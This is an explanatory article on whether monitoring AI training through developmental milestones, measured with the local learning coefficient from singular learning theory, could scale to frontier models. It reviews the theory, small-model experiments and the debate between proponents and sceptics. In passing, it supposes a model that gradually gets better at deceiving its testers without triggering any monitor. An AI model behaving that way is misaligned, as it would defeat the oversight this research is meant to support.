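# Monitoring AI training by developmental milestones: whether it scales to frontier models

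## How monitoring by developmental milestones is meant to work

Developmental monitoring is a proposed way to track an AI model's development during training. Researchers save copies of the model (checkpoints) at intervals, compute some measure of its internal state at each one, and look for points where the measure starts to behave differently. Proponents call these points developmental milestones and treat them as signs that a new structure or ability has formed. Researchers can then run safety tests on the checkpoints around a milestone, or analyze the network's internals there to find out what changed.

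The idea comes mostly from a small group of researchers who work with singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of statistical learning that Sumio Watanabe and his students developed over about twenty years. So far the method has worked in networks with thousands to millions of parameters (the numbers a network learns). Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are far larger, and their training is messier.

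Training has several phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After every batch of text, an optimiser, usually some variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss, which is the average error of the predictions. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, and the optimiser makes the kinds of attempts that received a high reward more likely. Developers already save checkpoints throughout training, and monitoring can use them.

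During training, the loss usually falls smoothly, while individual abilities can appear abruptly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that if a little extra training can bring a new capability, tests on intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model. An internal measure might help because nobody has to guess in advance which ability will appear. But the survey also warns that internal and behavioural changes need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt. The internal change would have to come first to give early warning, because a later one would only confirm what ordinary tests had already found.

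Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, train a model and estimate its local learning coefficient (LLC) at many checkpoints. They divide the run into stages wherever the curve of estimates flattens out, then search each stage for changes in the network's structure and behaviour. This gave them five stages in a language model of about three million parameters. The LLC is also the main candidate measure for larger models, and most of the disagreement about scaling is about what its value means.

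### The loss landscape and the local learning coefficient

If a network had only two parameters, each setting of the two would be a point on a map, and the loss at that setting would be the height of the ground. This surface is called the loss landscape, and training is a noisy walk downhill on it. A real network has the same kind of landscape in millions or billions of dimensions.

At many points in the loss landscape, the parameters can move in some directions without changing the loss. This is called degeneracy. Some degeneracy is the same everywhere and so is uninformative. In a common type of network, for example, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out always leaves the function unchanged. Other degeneracy depends on the solution the network has found. If a solution leaves part of the network unused, the parameters of that part can vary freely, which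 isn't possible when the solution depends on every part. The amount of degeneracy therefore gives some information about how the network is solving its task.

Classical statistics excludes this freedom by assuming that models are "regular". In a regular model, different parameter settings always give different predictions, and the Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast the predictions change as the parameters move in each direction, has no flat directions. Neural networks break both assumptions, and statisticians call such models singular.

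The LLC puts a number on the freedom near one particular setting $w^*$, a local minimum of the loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through volume. Take all the settings near $w^*$ whose loss lies within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$, and call the volume they fill $V(\epsilon)$. As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume, and it does so according to a power law:

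$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. Some minima add a logarithmic factor, but this doesn't change the exponent. When the LLC is low, a relatively large share of the good settings remains as the tolerance tightens, so the solution is simple in the sense that it takes little precision to specify. Lau and colleagues also describe $\lambda$ as about the number of extra bits of information needed to stay within an already small tolerance when it is halved.

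Three small cases show how the number behaves.

Suppose first that the data determine all $d$ parameters, so that the loss rises quadratically in every direction. The region where the loss stays within $\epsilon$ of its minimum then extends a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ along each of the $d$ axes. Its volume is therefore proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$, and the LLC is $d/2$. The curvature affects only the constant $c$, so Hoogland and colleagues advise against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a valley.

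Now suppose a model has two parameters $u$ and $v$ with loss $(u+v)^2$. The loss depends only on their sum, so raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The settings with loss below $\epsilon$ form a strip along the line $u+v=0$, with a width proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and a length that does not depend on $\epsilon$. The LLC is 1/2, compared with 1 if both parameters were pinned.

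A single parameter whose loss rises as $u^4$ matters, but only weakly. The loss stays within $\epsilon$ as long as $u$ stays within $\epsilon^{1/4}$ of zero, so the LLC is 1/4. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a parameter under a squared loss can move by 0.01 and a parameter under a fourth-power loss by 0.1. The introductory essay *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* uses a loss of this kind to explain why counting curved directions is the wrong way to measure effective dimension. The curvature at the minimum is zero, so the count would be zero even though the loss rises on both sides.

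The contributions of independent directions to the LLC add up, so a loss of $u^2+v^4+w^4$ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. Each direction contributes at most 1/2, so the LLC can't exceed half the parameter count. It is something like half the number of parameters the solution uses, where a parameter can count fractionally. The LLC depends on the data as well as the weights, because the data shape the loss landscape.

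### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

Nobody can measure a volume in a million dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues estimate the exponent by jostling the parameters and recording how much the loss suffers:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big[\text{average loss of the draws} - \text{loss at the checkpoint}\big]$$

The draws are parameter settings near the checkpoint $w^*$. A sampler picks them at random with probability proportional to

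$$\exp\!\big(-n\beta\,L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\big)$$

where $L_n(w)$ is the average loss of the setting $w$ on $n$ examples. The factor $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. When $n\beta$ is large, the draws keep to settings with very low loss, and when it is small they roam over higher ground. Lau and colleagues set $\beta = 1/\log n$ (all logarithms here are natural ones), a value for which Watanabe's theory links the average loss of the draws to the quantity they are after. The last symbol, $\gamma$, is the localization strength, a spring that pulls each draw back towards the checkpoint so that the estimate describes this solution and not some better one over the next hill.

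This recipe returns the exponent of a volume because the draws' average excess loss is proportional to that exponent. If the volume scales as $\epsilon^\lambda$, then, ignoring the spring, a draw's excess loss $\epsilon$ has a probability density proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\epsilon}$. This is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying the mean by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. For example, with ten pinned parameters and $n\beta = 1000$, the draws' loss is on average 0.005 higher than the checkpoint's, and 1000 times 0.005 is 5, half the number of pinned parameters.

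The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at the checkpoint and takes steps much like those of ordinary training, each on a small batch of data, but adds the pull of the spring and random noise to every step. A step takes about as much compute as a training step.

Hoogland and colleagues found that using the formula's $\beta = 1/\log n$ on a large dataset forces the sampler to take tiny steps, so they replaced $n$ with the batch size. With batches of 100 examples, $n\beta$ becomes 100/log 100, or 21.7. This substitution changes the scale of the landscape features the sampler can detect, so two research groups can report different LLCs for the same network. The sampler also needs tuning, and a badly tuned one can diverge or return negative estimates.

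A more basic departure is that the LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still get stable estimates throughout training if the localization is strong enough, but they call the reason an open problem. One possibility they suggest is that the estimator gives the LLC of a different landscape, where the current parameters are at a stationary point.

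Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and one of the main developers of the method, told the interviewer Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the estimates' absolute values are most likely wrong for language models, and that he and his colleagues trust the changes more. Monitoring needs only the changes. The LessWrong post *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* goes further, arguing that in almost all settings the measured number does not primarily reflect the geometry of a singularity, because a loss function's being singular is an unstable property. If that is right, the estimate may still be a useful gauge of something, but it would lose its connection to the theorem that gives a reason to expect milestones.

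### Why the theory predicts jumps

That theorem is about Bayesian learning, which is a different procedure from training a network. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings instead of choosing one. The distribution starts as the prior, and each example shifts probability towards the settings that predicted it well. The distribution after $n$ examples is the posterior, and "learning" here means the change in the posterior as $n$ grows.

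To see which kind of solution holds most of the probability, split the parameter space into regions, each around its own local minimum. The free energy $F$ of a region is minus the logarithm of its share of the probability, up to a constant common to all regions, so the region with the lowest free energy dominates. For large $n$, Watanabe proved that

$$F \approx n\,L + \lambda \log n$$

where $L$ is the loss at the bottom of the region and $\lambda$ its LLC.

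After $n$ examples, the probability of a setting with excess loss $\epsilon$ has been multiplied by $e^{-n\epsilon}$, so only settings with excess loss below about $1/n$ still contribute much. By the definition of the LLC, these settings fill a volume of about $(1/n)^\lambda$, and the negative logarithm of that volume is the second term, $\lambda\log n$.

So accuracy and simplicity trade off, and the terms of trade change as data accumulate, because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$. Compare a simple region with a higher loss and a complex region with a lower loss. With few examples the simple region wins. The two draw level at the sample size $n^*$ where their free energies match:

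$$n^* L_{\text{simple}} + \lambda_{\text{simple}}\log n^* = n^* L_{\text{complex}} + \lambda_{\text{complex}}\log n^*$$

Collecting the terms gives

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{complex}}-\lambda_{\text{simple}}}{L_{\text{simple}}-L_{\text{complex}}}$$

Suppose the complex solution has an LLC higher by 10 and a loss lower by 0.01 than the simple one. The ratio of these differences is 1,000, so the equation is satisfied at about 9,100 examples. The switch is quick: at 8,600 examples the odds still favour the simple region by about 100 to 1, and by 9,640 they favour the complex one by about the same margin. If the loss were lower by only 0.001, the switch would come at roughly 117,000 examples, nearly thirteen times as many. The solution can therefore change abruptly when two smooth curves cross, without any abrupt change in the data. *Phase Transition in Machine Learning*,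 a brief web account of the theory, describes all of deep learning as a series of such jumps from one singularity to another.

The formula leaves out smaller terms that matter at modest sample sizes. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, checked it on an 18-parameter network that compresses six features into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its solutions look like polygons, with one corner for each feature the network represents. The pentagon has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.06874; the hexagon has 8.5 and 0.04819. The two-term formula puts the switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues added a constant term for the prior and got 601. When they sampled the posterior at different sample sizes, the switch came between 600 and 700. This is a good result for the theory,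 but it is also a reason for caution about predicted dates, since a term that theorists usually drop raised the prediction by about a third in a network this small.

### From jumps to milestones

In this Bayesian picture, the LLC of the dominant solution stays flat over a range of sample sizes, then jumps, then stays flat again. Hoogland and colleagues apply this pattern to training, but in larger models they expect the changes to be gradual, with brief pauses where the model stays near one solution. This leads to the plateau rule, under which each flat spot in the LLC curve is a milestone marking the boundary between two developmental stages, and the stages are the climbs and descents in between.

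They fit a smooth curve through the noisy estimates and take its slope against the logarithm of training time, because changes slow down as training goes on. They mark a boundary where the slope crosses zero or reaches a local minimum below a small threshold. A program can do this once someone has chosen the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, whether to use time or its logarithm, and the threshold, but the boundaries depend on those choices. A flat spot is also hard to recognise until the curve starts moving again, so anyone applying the rule to a live run would detect a milestone at least one checkpoint late.

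The theory does not cover every stage that the rule detects. Its standard example is a jump to lower loss and higher LLC, but in some of the stages that Hoogland and colleagues found, the LLC falls, meaning that the network becomes simpler. This is consistent with the theory, since a lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy. They still regard a full account of such stages as an open problem.

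The same sampler can provide a different marker. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) measure how the losses on two examples vary together across the draws. Near a switch, the posterior splits between an old solution and a new one, and the losses on examples where the two solutions disagree start to rise and fall together, or in opposition. This effect peaks when the split is even. In a small network that learned to tell plants from animals, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats, the peaks occurred when the network began to learn a new level of distinction. These peaks have an advantage over plateaus because the examples involved give a clue to what the model is learning.

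### Bayesian transitions and transitions in gradient descent

Frontier models are trained with SGD rather than by Bayesian updating. SGD moves a single setting of the parameters along one path, and a transition occurs when that path lingers near one critical point of the loss and then moves to another. Chen and colleagues state that such a transition has no necessary relation to a jump in the posterior. The posterior can come to favor a different region of parameter space while a high loss barrier keeps SGD from crossing to it. In their toy network, the posterior shifted from the pentagon to the hexagon, as the formula predicted, but they never saw SGD make the same move.

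They propose a link in the other direction, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: when a transition happens in training, there is also a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. Their free energy calculations support this for all but two of the transitions they recorded, and were inconclusive for those two. If the hypothesis holds generally, it gives monitors a reason to read a jump in the LLC as a real change of solution. But it doesn't guarantee that a jump the formula predicts will show up in training, so monitors can't use the formula to schedule milestones ahead of time.

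Murfet made the same concession to Filan, describing the step from Bayesian learning to SGD as a prediction one might make by assuming the two are similar, and then test. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds little reason in advance to expect SGD to favour singular solutions, but notes growing evidence that it does.

Some theory narrows the gap between SGD and Bayesian inference. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) treats SGD late in training as slow diffusion through a porous material. It shows that, with large batches and reasonable learning rates, the distribution SGD settles into locally is a modified Bayesian posterior, tilted towards regions that SGD can reach. The derivation assumes that the LLC is roughly constant in the neighbourhood, which, according to the paper, tends to hold away from phase transitions. This limits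 the result's use for monitoring, because it supports the Bayesian reading on the plateaus but leaves open what happens during the jumps.

The horizontal axis, $n$, counts examples in the theorem, and no known rule converts an $n^*$ of 9,100 into a training step. The theorem also assumes that every example is drawn independently from one fixed source. Pretraining on well-mixed text comes fairly close to that, but fine-tuning changes the source, and in reinforcement learning the source shifts continually because the model's own attempts become the data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, replacing loss with regret (the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the model receives). It predicts that training should move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex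 ones with low regret, but this prediction also relies on treating the optimiser as if it were a Bayesian learner.

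## The main views on whether the method scales

The theory gives a reason to expect milestones, but it doesn't show that a frontier model's training contains any that a monitor could detect. Some researchers think the method will transfer to large models once the engineering is done. Others think only finer versions of the measurement will scale. Sceptics expect large models to learn the most worrying abilities too diffusely for a monitor to see distinct steps. The method's developers have defended both of the first two views, so the sharpest disagreement is between them and the sceptics.

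### Why proponents look for sudden changes

Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues set out the research programme in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. They wanted to detect structural changes and trace each one to a subset of the weights. In the best case, developers could step in before a dangerous ability such as deception formed, or abort the run.

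John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in the comments that the idea had been undersold. In his view, a model changes slowly between transitions, so people watching from outside can see where its behaviour is heading and have time to respond. Extrapolation fails at a transition, so transitions are the most important points in training to detect.

Proponents told a reader that they don't necessarily expect every dangerous capability to arrive suddenly, but that the sudden ones are the most important place to start because nobody can anticipate them. Wentworth's argument also depends on someone watching the right behaviour. If a model slowly gets better at deceiving its testers and nobody has a test for that, the gradual change gives no warning, and a monitor that flags only jumps would miss it too.

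Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways the programme could fail:

- Transitions might be too rare, with most abilities forming gradually.
- They might be so frequent that nobody can sort the important ones from the trivial.
- A single transition might involve most of the model, and so be as hard to interpret as the whole network.
- The structures that form might be too isolated from each other to add up to an understanding of the final model.

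Supporters answered the worry about model size by citing experiments in which networks performed very well even when researchers confined learning to a tiny subspace of the parameters. The sceptics' main objections became that milestones were too rare or too frequent.

### Scaling as an engineering problem

Timaeus, a research organisation launched in 2023 to pursue this programme, makes the most confident case for scaling. In a review of its work in 2024, it reported that applying LLC estimation and related techniques to models with billions of parameters had removed its main concerns about tractability.

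Timaeus described three practical obstacles. First, sampling takes more memory than training, but the standard ways of splitting a model across many chips keep this manageable. Second, Timaeus had feared that larger models would need too many draws, but a few hundred were often enough. Third, trying every combination of the sampler's settings, such as the noise scale and the localization strength, takes too much compute on a large model. Borrowing from adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter, improved the results and made them less dependent on the exact settings. Timaeus concluded, as a rule of thumb, that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it. For 2025, it planned to reach tens of billions of parameters and possibly hundreds of billions.

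The other half of the argument is that the method needs no list of abilities to look for. Carroll, a co-author of the small-transformer study by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, wrote that researchers can discover the stages in a "model- and data-agnostic way". The estimator takes in the parameters, some data and the loss, and its formula doesn't refer to any particular skill. A benchmark for writing malware, by contrast, detects only that skill. If the argument is right, the method should become more useful as models grow, because evaluators find it harder to guess what a more capable model might learn.

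There is some evidence that stages carry over between models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that language models of different designs and sizes go through the same three phases as they move from relying on single-word frequency to relying on longer sequences.

Proponents also hope the method can give early warning of transitions. In the comments on the 2023 post, Daniel Murfet wrote that performance on training and test data lags behind a transition, and that in a toy model the learning coefficient seemed to reflect the transition sooner. He didn't know whether this would be soon enough to catch a structure as it begins to form.

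Timaeus showed that it could compute estimates for models with billions of parameters, but the developmental stages in the same review all come from small transformers. A stable estimate at one checkpoint doesn't establish that the curve across many checkpoints will have flat spots, or that a flat spot will mean anything. Timaeus itself wrote that its small-model results did not settle whether the techniques would scale to models with hundreds of billions of parameters or make a difference to safety.

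### The case for finer measurements

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues expected changes in larger models to be more gradual than in their own, and a whole-model LLC curve might miss them because it reduces the entire network to one number. Suppose a model's estimated LLC is 10,000 and repeated runs of the sampler differ by 1 per cent, or 100. If an attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, takes on a new role that raises the total by 30, the change is too small to distinguish from the noise. But if that head's own LLC rose from 20 to 50, a curve for the head alone would show it clearly.

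Refined LLCs provide such curves. Researchers can refine by weights, letting the sampler move only the parameters of one part of the model while the rest stay fixed, or by data, computing the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code. Susceptibilities measure how a part of the model responds to a small change in the mix of training data. Timaeus describes its tools as having steadily increased in resolution, from the basic LLC to the refined versions and then to susceptibilities.

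Proponents also responded to the worry that transitions would be too frequent to monitor. They expect transitions to vary in size, with the largest the easiest to find. A large one, such as the onset of in-context learning (a language model's ability to use patterns from earlier in the same text), changes how the whole network computes, while a small one might involve only a few features. Because small transitions are hard to detect, proponents did not expect them to overwhelm a monitor. But they acknowledged that there might be a few large transitions that anyone can spot without new theory, then a gap, and then only transitions so small that studying them takes enormous compute or much better ideas. The method would be of little use if the transitions that matter for safety were all in the last group.

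More resolution would have been useful even for the small language model. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which applies susceptibilities to that model, reports that the whole-model curve had marked out a fifth stage, but researchers had not determined the main change during it. Someone monitoring training with that curve would know that something had changed but not what it was.

Finer measurement takes more compute and weakens the claim that the method needs no advance knowledge. A program can list every attention head in a network, but someone has to choose the kinds of data, and a poor choice could miss the ability that matters. Tracking thousands of curves would also produce false alarms. If each of 10,000 curves had a 1 per cent chance of showing a spurious flat spot between two checkpoints, a monitor would have to sort through about 100 false alarms at each new checkpoint.

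### The sceptics' case

The two sides debated this in detail on LessWrong, in the comments on Järviniemi (2024), *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*. The main sceptic, who reported low confidence and little familiarity with the theory, expected a model to learn the important behaviours across a large share of its parameters. The sceptic thought this learning might not look like a transition at all, or might consist of a huge number of tiny transitions that average out into something messier.

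Averaging can hide abrupt learning. Suppose an ability is the average of 1,000 subskills, and the model picks up each one in a single jump. Each jump moves the overall score by a tenth of a percentage point. If the jumps come at different times, the curve looks smooth, and no checkpoint stands out as the one where the ability formed.

The sceptic also had an explanation for the steps in small models that doesn't use singular learning theory. Some abilities need several components to work together. Let two components have strengths $a$ and $b$, and suppose the model does well only when their product is close to 1, so that the loss is $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$. While $b$ is tiny, strengthening $a$ hardly helps, and while $a$ is tiny, strengthening $b$ hardly helps, so both grow slowly at first. If they start out equal, gradient descent makes their product $p=ab$ follow

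$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(1-p)$$

This equation gives an S-shaped curve. Starting from one millionth, $p$ takes 5.8 units of time to reach 0.1, but only 2.2 more to reach 0.9.

On this account, the stages in the three-million-parameter language model's development reflect the order in which its components became available. It first learned pairs of neighbouring tokens because it could not yet use information about position. Once it could, it was able to learn longer phrases. Later it formed heads that attend to the previous token and, at around the same time, heads that do something like induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

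The two explanations are compatible. In the example above, the point $a=b=0$ is a critical point of the loss, and a path that lingers there before moving on is a transition in Chen and colleagues' sense. So the sceptic can accept that small models learn in steps. The disagreement is about how much we can infer from those steps about large models, and whether the LLC is a better guide to them than simpler measures.

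They also disagreed about how sudden transitions are. A participant more sympathetic to the theory supposed that most take relatively few training steps. The sceptic replied that all the known ones seem to take more than about 5 per cent of a run on a logarithmic scale, but put a question mark on the figure. In a run of a million steps, that is a factor of two, so a transition of that length that began at step 100,000 would end at step 200,000. Evaluators would have time to react, but many other changes could overlap with it.

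Finally, the sceptic questioned the method's usefulness, arguing that researchers could have learned when the small transformer acquired each ability by testing it at every checkpoint. The sceptic added that almost any measure of large changes in the network would have detected the same stages.

Proponents accepted the concern about the number of transitions and described their work on refined LLCs as the response to it. They said they had chosen cases that others could check independently because they were trying at that point to find out whether the measurements reflected anything real.

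They also pointed to the stages in which the LLC falls while the loss hardly changes. They had predicted such stages from the free energy formula in 2023, then found one in the language model and two in transformers trained on linear regression, a simple curve-fitting task. Curvature measures might have detected some of these stages, but apparently not the second one in the regression models.

This is a better reply than the stages that coincide with a visible drop in loss, because here the LLC picked up something that the most obvious alternative missed. But the result still comes from very small models, and nobody has tied these simplifying stages to a dangerous ability. The sceptic said that interesting predictions from the theory, or a notable improvement in predicting how models behave, would change their mind substantially. The proponents agreed that the proof was still to come.

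Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, reviewed the 2023 post and called the programme one of the most interesting in the field, but was not convinced that transitions should be its main focus. The theory might explain how networks generalise to new situations, which would matter whether or not training proceeds in jumps. If Kosoy is right, singular learning theory could succeed as a science of deep learning even if milestone monitoring fails.

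### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus began in October 2023 with four people and a budget of $145,000. In its founding announcement, it named singular learning theory and developmental interpretability as its current work, and said it expected to create evaluations based on an understanding of models. By its 2024 review, it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the coming year.

The review already describes wider goals. Timaeus was working on two near-term applications with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One was to tell whether a model had passed a test by memorising or by generalising. The other was to find theoretical limits on how far a model's weights can be compressed, which affects how easily someone could steal them. Neither involves watching a training run for milestones. Timaeus still called the developmental perspective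 central, but it also planned to help shape what models learn through the choice of training data.

In 2026, Timaeus researchers and members of AISI's alignment team founded a nonprofit called Sequent. The founding team included Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and Geoffrey Irving, who had been AISI's chief scientist. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported the launch on 15 June. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced a new name, Resolution, because a formal verification startup was already called Sequent.

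Resolution aims to find principled reasons, ahead of time, for confidence that a superintelligent system would behave well. Singular learning theory is part of one of its research areas. Others include scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help supervise stronger ones. The launch post contains no programme for detecting capability milestones, though it expresses the hope that learning theory will show which periods of training are most critical and when to intervene to influence a model's behaviour. A developer would need to recognise those periods to use them, so some form of monitoring may return as part of that work, but the purpose has shifted from raising an alarm towards steering the model's behaviour.

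The UK government's AISI had a similar emphasis. The goal of *Learning Theory*, a research agenda for its Alignment Project, is to measure the main factors that influence learning and use them to control it.

Resolution received a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, so money is no longer the obvious constraint. It plans to spend its computing budget on small and medium-scale experiments and has ruled out large training runs. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Resolution hopes to develop ideas in theory, test them at small scale, and in some cases work with AI companies at larger scale. A trial of milestone monitoring on a frontier model would therefore need a company willing to share its checkpoints or run the measurements itself.

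### Where the views part

The three views give different answers to these questions:

1. Did the work on small models reveal anything that simpler measures would have missed?
2. How quickly does the cost of a reliable estimate rise as models grow?
3. Does an LLC estimate still measure complexity in a large model, or only something that tends to move with it?
4. Can a monitor tell a real milestone from the effect of a new learning rate or a new mix of data?
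5. Could reward serve as the signal when a model trains by reinforcement learning?
6. Do sudden gains on small tasks predict sudden gains in general capability, or do they average out?
7. What would an internal measure add for a developer who can already test every checkpoint?

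## What the method has found in small models

Most of the evidence for developmental milestones comes from four sets of experiments, on networks with between 18 and about 3.4 million parameters. In the smallest network, the researchers could calculate some LLCs exactly. In the others, they could only check whether their LLC estimates changed when something recognisable changed in the network.

### Matching steps in a toy autoencoder

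Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior of their 18-parameter network to test the free energy formula, and they also trained it with SGD. During training, the loss repeatedly stayed flat, dropped suddenly and went flat again, and each drop came with a jump in the estimated LLC. They call the pair of curves "opposing staircases".

They trained on 1,000 examples and started each run near a high-loss, four-cornered solution. A run from there soon passes through several other solutions, which makes transitions easier to observe. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs at random draws from the posterior. Flat stretches in the loss again appeared at the values of solutions they had derived mathematically, and lower-loss solutions had higher LLC estimates.

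One of the transitions shows what the LLC measures. The pentagon solution represents five of the six features and always outputs zero for the sixth. SGD can move from there to a variant that always outputs 1/12 for the sixth feature, which is that feature's average value. This lowers the loss from 0.06874 to 0.06180 but requires more precise parameters. In the pentagon, the sixth feature's two weights and bias can vary within limits because the output stays at zero. In the variant, all three need particular values, which adds 3 × 1/2 to the LLC and raises it from 7 to 8.5.

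The sampler did less well than the theory. Unless Chen and colleagues tuned it further, it returned impossible negative estimates for the most degenerate solutions. It still ranked the solutions in the right order.

*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a 2024 post that accompanied the transformer experiments, points out that a language model's loss does not pass through a series of plateaus and that its gradients never come close to zero. For such a model, the rule that a flat spot in the LLC curve marks a milestone is a guess, which can be tested by looking for other changes that line up with the flat spots.

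### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 3.36 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of text. They chose a design that other researchers had already taken apart, so they knew it would form induction heads. Training ran for 50,000 steps at a constant learning rate, with a checkpoint every 10 steps. The flat spots in the LLC curve gave these stages:

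| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Position in the text, and common n-grams (short token sequences) |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | First part of the induction circuit |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Rest of the induction circuit |
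| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

They used a different test for each stage. For LM1, they counted how often each token follows every other token in the training data and measured how far the model's predictions were from those frequencies. The distance was smallest around step 900, when the predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible score (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.4 bits).

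Hoogland and colleagues tested LM2 in two ways. First, they set the model's positional embedding, the learned numbers that encode where each token is in the text, to zero and measured the loss again. This made almost no difference up to step 900, but after that it made the predictions worse. Second, they took 1,000 common n-grams of each length, such as "L/in/ux", and compared the loss on the final token with the loss at the same position in ordinary text, because a model that is improving at everything would also improve on n-grams. The model improved much faster on n-grams of three and four tokens than on ordinary text.

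The tests for LM3 and LM4 covered the induction circuit, in which heads in the first layer attend to the previous token, and heads in the second layer use that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The tests used sequences of random tokens, so that knowledge of English could not help. During LM3 and LM4, two first-layer heads put a growing share of their attention on the previous token. During LM4, two second-layer heads began attending from the second occurrence of a token back to the first. At the same time, the loss on the 500th token of a text fell relative to the loss on the 50th, so the model had begun to make better use of a long context.

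The best matches are at step 900, when the bigram score reached its minimum and the positional embedding began to matter, and the later matches are looser. Some first-layer heads were already attending more to the previous token in LM2, before the stage in which the circuit supposedly begins. The second-layer induction heads also began reading from first-layer heads near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before in-context learning appeared. An early internal sign like this would be useful for monitoring, but it showed up in a score designed for this circuit, and the researchers already knew which heads would become part of the circuit.

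Two of the five stages remain unexplained. The LLC fell by 1.57 in LM3, after rising by 48.9 over the first two stages. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may have to do with interactions between heads, and the accompanying post calls it mysterious. The fall probably isn't noise, since they found stages LM1 to LM4 with each of five random seeds.

The method did less well on LM5. This stage takes up two thirds of the run, and the loss fell almost twice as much as in LM3, yet none of the tests showed a significant change. LM5 split into two further stages in three of the five runs, but the estimates are noisy late in training, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusion from the split. The model was evidently still learning something during LM5's 33,000 steps, but neither the curve nor the tests showed what it was.

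A one-layer version of the model behaved much the same at step 900 as the two-layer version. But step 900 is the second boundary in its LLC curve, because the estimate dropped between steps 400 and 900, and nobody investigated closely why. Hoogland and colleagues think the plateau at the end of LM1 may stand out partly because the model's vocabulary had only 5,000 tokens, a tenth of the size of the one it was cut down from. They reason that each bigram would be much rarer in a larger vocabulary. If they are right, the same milestone would be fainter in a model with a normal vocabulary.

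### Five stages in a regression model

The second transformer had 51,717 parameters and was trained for 500,000 steps on a synthetic task. Each training sequence has its own hidden rule, a list of four random numbers, and contains eight examples. Each example consists of an input of four numbers and the output that the rule produces, plus some noise. To predict an output well, the model has to work out the rule from the earlier examples in the sequence, so any skill it gains is in-context learning.

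| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learned to predict about zero every time |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learned to infer the rule from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Got worse on unusually large inputs; weights collapsed |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Collapse spread to earlier layers |
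| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

The hidden rules average out to zero, so a model that ignores the examples does best by always predicting zero. Hoogland and colleagues found that the average squared size of the predictions reached its minimum, about 0.1, just after LR1 ended. For LR2, they again compared the loss late in a sequence with the loss early in it, and saw the model begin to benefit from the examples.

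LR3 and LR4 are the most interesting stages for monitoring. The test loss alone showed only slow improvement, but when Hoogland and colleagues tested the model on inputs several times larger than usual, its in-context learning had got worse. The model was specialising in the range of inputs it normally saw, and the LLC fell as it did so.

Hoogland and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the fall in the LLC. In these stages, many of the weights in the layer normalisation modules, which rescale the signals passing between layers, shrank towards zero. Once such a weight is zero, the parameters that read the signal it scales have no effect, and each parameter that becomes completely free lowers the LLC by 1/2. It would take about 88 freed parameters to produce the fall of 44.1. However, the argument strictly needs the weights to reach zero, and many only came close. The researchers present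 it as a source of intuition and do not claim that it accounts for the whole fall.

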